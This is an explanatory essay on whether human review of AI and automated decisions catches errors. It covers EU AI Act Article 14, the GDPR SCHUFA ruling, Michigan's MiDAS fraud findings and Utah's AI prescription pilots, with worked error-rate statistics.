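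Having the agent mark its judgement calls is the remedy that best fits Anthropic's trial with the farming cooperative, where analysts mostly adopted whichever method their agent argued for. An agent could write, for example, that it had measured yield per hectare, that yield per unit of cost was also defensible, and that the second would bring the gain below the board's threshold. This takes the analyst perhaps a minute per choice. But an analysis can contain dozens of small choices, and analysts who get a note about each will soon stop reading them, as doctors do with drug alerts. The agent would have to flag only the few choices that could change the answer, which it can often identify by running the analysis both ways.

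The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has asked to improve their skills should get a different kind of help. The constitution also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking.

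OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions tell the company's models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, flatter users or simply agree with them. They also tell the models to express uncertainty and to describe the significant views fairly where a question has several. Neither document has a general rule that the model should ask for the user's answer first.

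These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they don't show that users check more as a result. They also don't cover choices that an assistant doesn't recognise it has made. An agent that measures yield per hectare because most studies do has no agenda and isn't uncertain about its arithmetic, so it might follow every rule and still not mention an alternative measure.

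Researchers could test the remedy by repeating the farming trial with agents that present both options at each decision, in random order. If analysts still mostly chose the first option, presenting both would not be enough to return the choice to them. If the order made little difference, and analysts chose differently for a cooperative short of land than for one short of money, that would be good evidence that they were making the choice themselves.

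## Can a rule that a human must review decisions work?

A bank that finds its officers missing too many of the software's errors can change how the officers work. Legislators, however, write one rule for thousands of workplaces, usually before anyone has measured how well people there check a machine. They often require that a person be able to review the machine's decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

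The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains such a rule. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

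- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found nothing in its legislative history to explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The supplier has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the hospital or bank using the system decides how many cases each person reviews in a day. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no minimum time per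 case.

Awareness is also a weak protection. The physicians in Pakistan who followed a chatbot's planted errors had just completed 20 hours of training on AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a court or a technical standard might eventually require more than a warning and a stop button. But the text doesn't require a supplier to show that reviewers catch any particular share of errors.

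The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60 per cent of false matches and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. In practice the figure is probably lower, because a blurred photograph that fools the first person will often fool the second. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

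No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
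| Covered by EU product-safety law, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Already on the market, for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row could matter for a long time. If a supplier first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private banks without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

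The amendment also relaxed a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but an organisation that relies on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

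The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-reference company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

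The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law, because the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

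This ruling fits the evidence better than a test of whether a person was involved, because it depends on how much the score influenced the decision. But a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether a lender's officers defer to it or reach the same view themselves.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff can show whether loan officers are using their own judgment or following the score. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of people one point above the cutoff and 10 per cent of people one point below. The two groups should be almost identical in every other way, so the officers must be following the score in most of those cases, even if they believe otherwise.

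### What a review duty assumes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. These policies assume that people can notice and correct the software's mistakes, but Green argued that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Requiring review can also do harm, because the promise of review can make a flawed system look acceptable and lead agencies to adopt software they should have rejected.

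Whether a human-review rule does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose clerks working alone make 50 errors in 1,000 benefit decisions. Software makes 100, of which reviewers catch 40, leaving 60. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the rule prevents 40 errors. If the agency adopts the software because someone will review its decisions, and would otherwise have kept its clerks, the rule adds 10 errors.

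The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person overseeing an automated system that fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns of an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

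Blame can also make the review worse. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor overrules the tool, they have to document and justify the choice, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Accepting the tool's answer may put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy, but the doctor can point to the tool as a reason. Making reviewers more liable could therefore lead them to catch fewer of the tool's errors.

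### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. State law set some of those penalties at 400 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator.

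In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court, claimants alleged that the system sent people questionnaires and treated a late or missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Someone who had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their online account could miss the questionnaire.

The first state review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. It found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which cover more cases, including those referred to investigators.

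| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Findings were reversed about half as often when an investigator was involved, which suggests that human review is more than a formality. But investigators had also handled roughly 9,900 of the findings that the state later withdrew, so the review was a poor safeguard.

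The comparison can't show how many errors the investigators caught, because the figures cover only cases that ended in a penalty, not those investigators dismissed. Suppose the referred cases also began with an 85 per cent error rate, so that 85 of every 100 were wrong. If investigators upheld all 15 correct findings, a 44 per cent reversal rate means that they also upheld about 12 wrong ones and dismissed the other 73, a detection rate of 86 per cent. But the computer may have referred cases with better evidence. If only 44 per cent of those were wrong to begin with, investigators could have approved every one and produced the same figures.

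The reasons for the reversals suggest why even a careful investigator might have missed many errors. The agency listed these reasons in an interim statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), after re-examining 14,454 cases in which staff had been involved. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads the wages over all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming. An investigator who used the same method would reach the same wrong conclusion as the computer.

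Without those cases, the reversals would have been about 13 per cent of the cases re-examined. The US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging. Changing that one rule could prevent more errors than asking each investigator to be more careful.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency reported that in most reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In the wage cases, it reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so some of those people may have been working. The high reversal rates show that the agency lacked grounds for its accusations, and a wage record is poor evidence of intent.

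Michigan supports Green's claim that reviewers let many errors through, but it is a weaker test of his claim that review makes flawed systems acceptable. The agency let the computer settle most of the cases alone, so it evidently didn't need a reviewer's approval to justify using the system. Its statements also don't show the pattern Elish described, because in them the agency mentioned the computer program, the wage rule and a change of leadership but didn't blame individual investigators. Claimants lost money, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

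The right to contest a decision, which the GDPR treats as a safeguard, helped few of the Michigan claimants. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases from this period, about 7 per cent of the total. The state reversed some 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends partly on the relationship between the people who use a system and those it affects. Many claimants could have told the agency which weeks they had worked if anyone had reached them and asked.

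The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. A later court settlement made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Using trained staff was probably an improvement on a computer with an 85 per cent reversal rate, but the 44 per cent rate is a reason to measure how well the staff do, too.

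### Testing reviewers and watching the whole system

Green proposed requiring agencies to justify software before using it. An agency would need evidence that the software suits the task and that the proposed reviewers can do what the plan requires. The public could then examine this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

An agency could gather some of the evidence by testing reviewers on old cases with known answers, including some with planted errors. The answers must come from a source other than the agency's usual method. If Michigan had tested its investigators on cases it had settled by averaging wages, they could have scored well by repeating the mistake, but checking the answers against weekly payroll records would have exposed it.

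Testing before launch can't show how reviewers will behave after a year of uneventful checks, so the organisation also has to monitor results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three layers of it. For example, one person might correct a single scan report, while developers look for patterns across many reports and a compliance officer checks that the hospital and its supplier meet their obligations.

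Results from many cases can reveal a change that no individual would notice. Suppose 20 doctors each handle 50 cases a month with software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its error rate then rises to 6 per cent. Even a doctor who recognised every error would see an average of only three a month instead of one. About 8 per cent of doctors would see three or more in an ordinary month, so three errors would be weak evidence of a change. Across all 1,000 cases, errors would rise from about 20 to 60, which is very unlikely to be chance.

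The hospital can see this only if somebody collects the errors and finds the ones the doctors missed. That takes staff, but in Michigan a small sample would have been enough. At an 85 per cent error rate, about 17 of 20 randomly chosen computer findings would have been wrong. A competent recheck in the first month could have stopped a system that the agency went on using for nearly two years.

### Medical AI without a reviewer

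W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators should prepare for medical AI that is safe without an expert checking each answer (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*). He says clinicians often lack the time and training to catch the software's errors, and tend to defer to it. He wants developers to test how well their systems work with little clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples after a system goes on sale.

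A rule requiring human review can also keep a tool from helping patients who have no specialist nearby. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price gave the example of a tool that does work an ophthalmologist would otherwise do. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer, the tool can't help a town that has none. Comparing the tool with expert review is misleading in such a town, because the real alternative may be a long wait or no care.

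One of Price's examples also shows how hard the testing would be. Software that detected pneumonia from X-rays worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings rather than signs of disease. A developer would have to test the software in many places, including small clinics, before anyone could safely use it without review. These clinics are the least able to run such tests, and Price wants medical centres, policy makers and non-profit organisations to develop shared standards.

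Price expects clinicians to remain involved in many settings for now, and wants hospitals to define the clinicians' role. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether it is correct, and a doctor could do the explaining well while adding nothing to the checking.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a version of this approach in which humans review decisions less often as evidence builds up. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began one of the state's three new medical AI pilots, a one-year test in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

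ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

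In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) describes the final sample as weekly rather than monthly. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, comes from a short formula:

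> (1 − error rate)^number of cases = 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance that every case is correct. For 100 cases, that chance is 5 per cent when the error rate is about 3 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this error rate.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Highest compatible error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

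A first stage with no errors would therefore be weak evidence. Software that was wrong on 1 per cent of patients would have a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases. Five hundred cases without an error would be much more convincing, but they would not rule out an error rate of 0.6 per cent, which would mean 600 wrong prescriptions for every 100,000 patients.

These figures hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, 100 cases with no recorded errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 per cent, and 500 such cases with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. Two physicians should catch more errors than one, but they are reviewing prescriptions that the AI has already written, and the same plausible mistake could mislead both.

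Nolla also doesn't require full agreement. It could proceed after 95 agreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a true agreement rate of about 89 to 98 per cent. Some disagreements won't be errors, since two treatments may both suit the same patient.

In another Utah pilot, which uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's renewals, and agreement rose to 97 per cent after a second physician's review, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. If that pilot had Nolla's 95 per cent target, it would meet it only if agreement were counted after the second review.

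The requirement for no serious adverse events is easier to meet than it sounds. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a group of 500 patients would have a 95 per cent chance of showing no such harm. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription before a patient uses it, so patients' health reflects both the AI's decisions and the physicians'.

A low average error rate can also hide a group for whom the AI works badly. Suppose one patient in 50 has a different skin condition that looks like acne, and the AI gets a fifth of those patients wrong. Those errors would affect only 0.4 per cent of all patients. The first 100 patients would include about two people with the condition, and there is a 64 per cent chance that the AI would treat both correctly.

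The monthly sample could miss a moderate decline. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 2 per cent are wrong, there is a 13 per cent chance that the 100 a physician checks contain no errors.

Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That is enough to reveal fairly rare errors, if the cases resembled real patients and someone checked the answers reliably. The company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes.

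Legal responsibility is clearer here than in Elish's examples. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the service and forbids it to disclaim liability in its terms of use for harm caused by the AI's output. A physician who reviews one prescription in ten is therefore not the only one answerable for the other nine. The agreement also allows the company to share data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

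Not all doctors have accepted this gradual approach. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Its review stages are longer, covering 250 patients before the AI acts alone and another 1,000 afterwards.

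Acne is a cautious place to start, because Nolla's AI prescribes only treatments for the skin and refers patients who need other drugs to a clinician. An error rate of half a per cent might be acceptable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in AI treatment of influenza and urinary tract infections. Five hundred adult acne cases without an error would be weak evidence that the AI can safely treat younger patients or those other illnesses.
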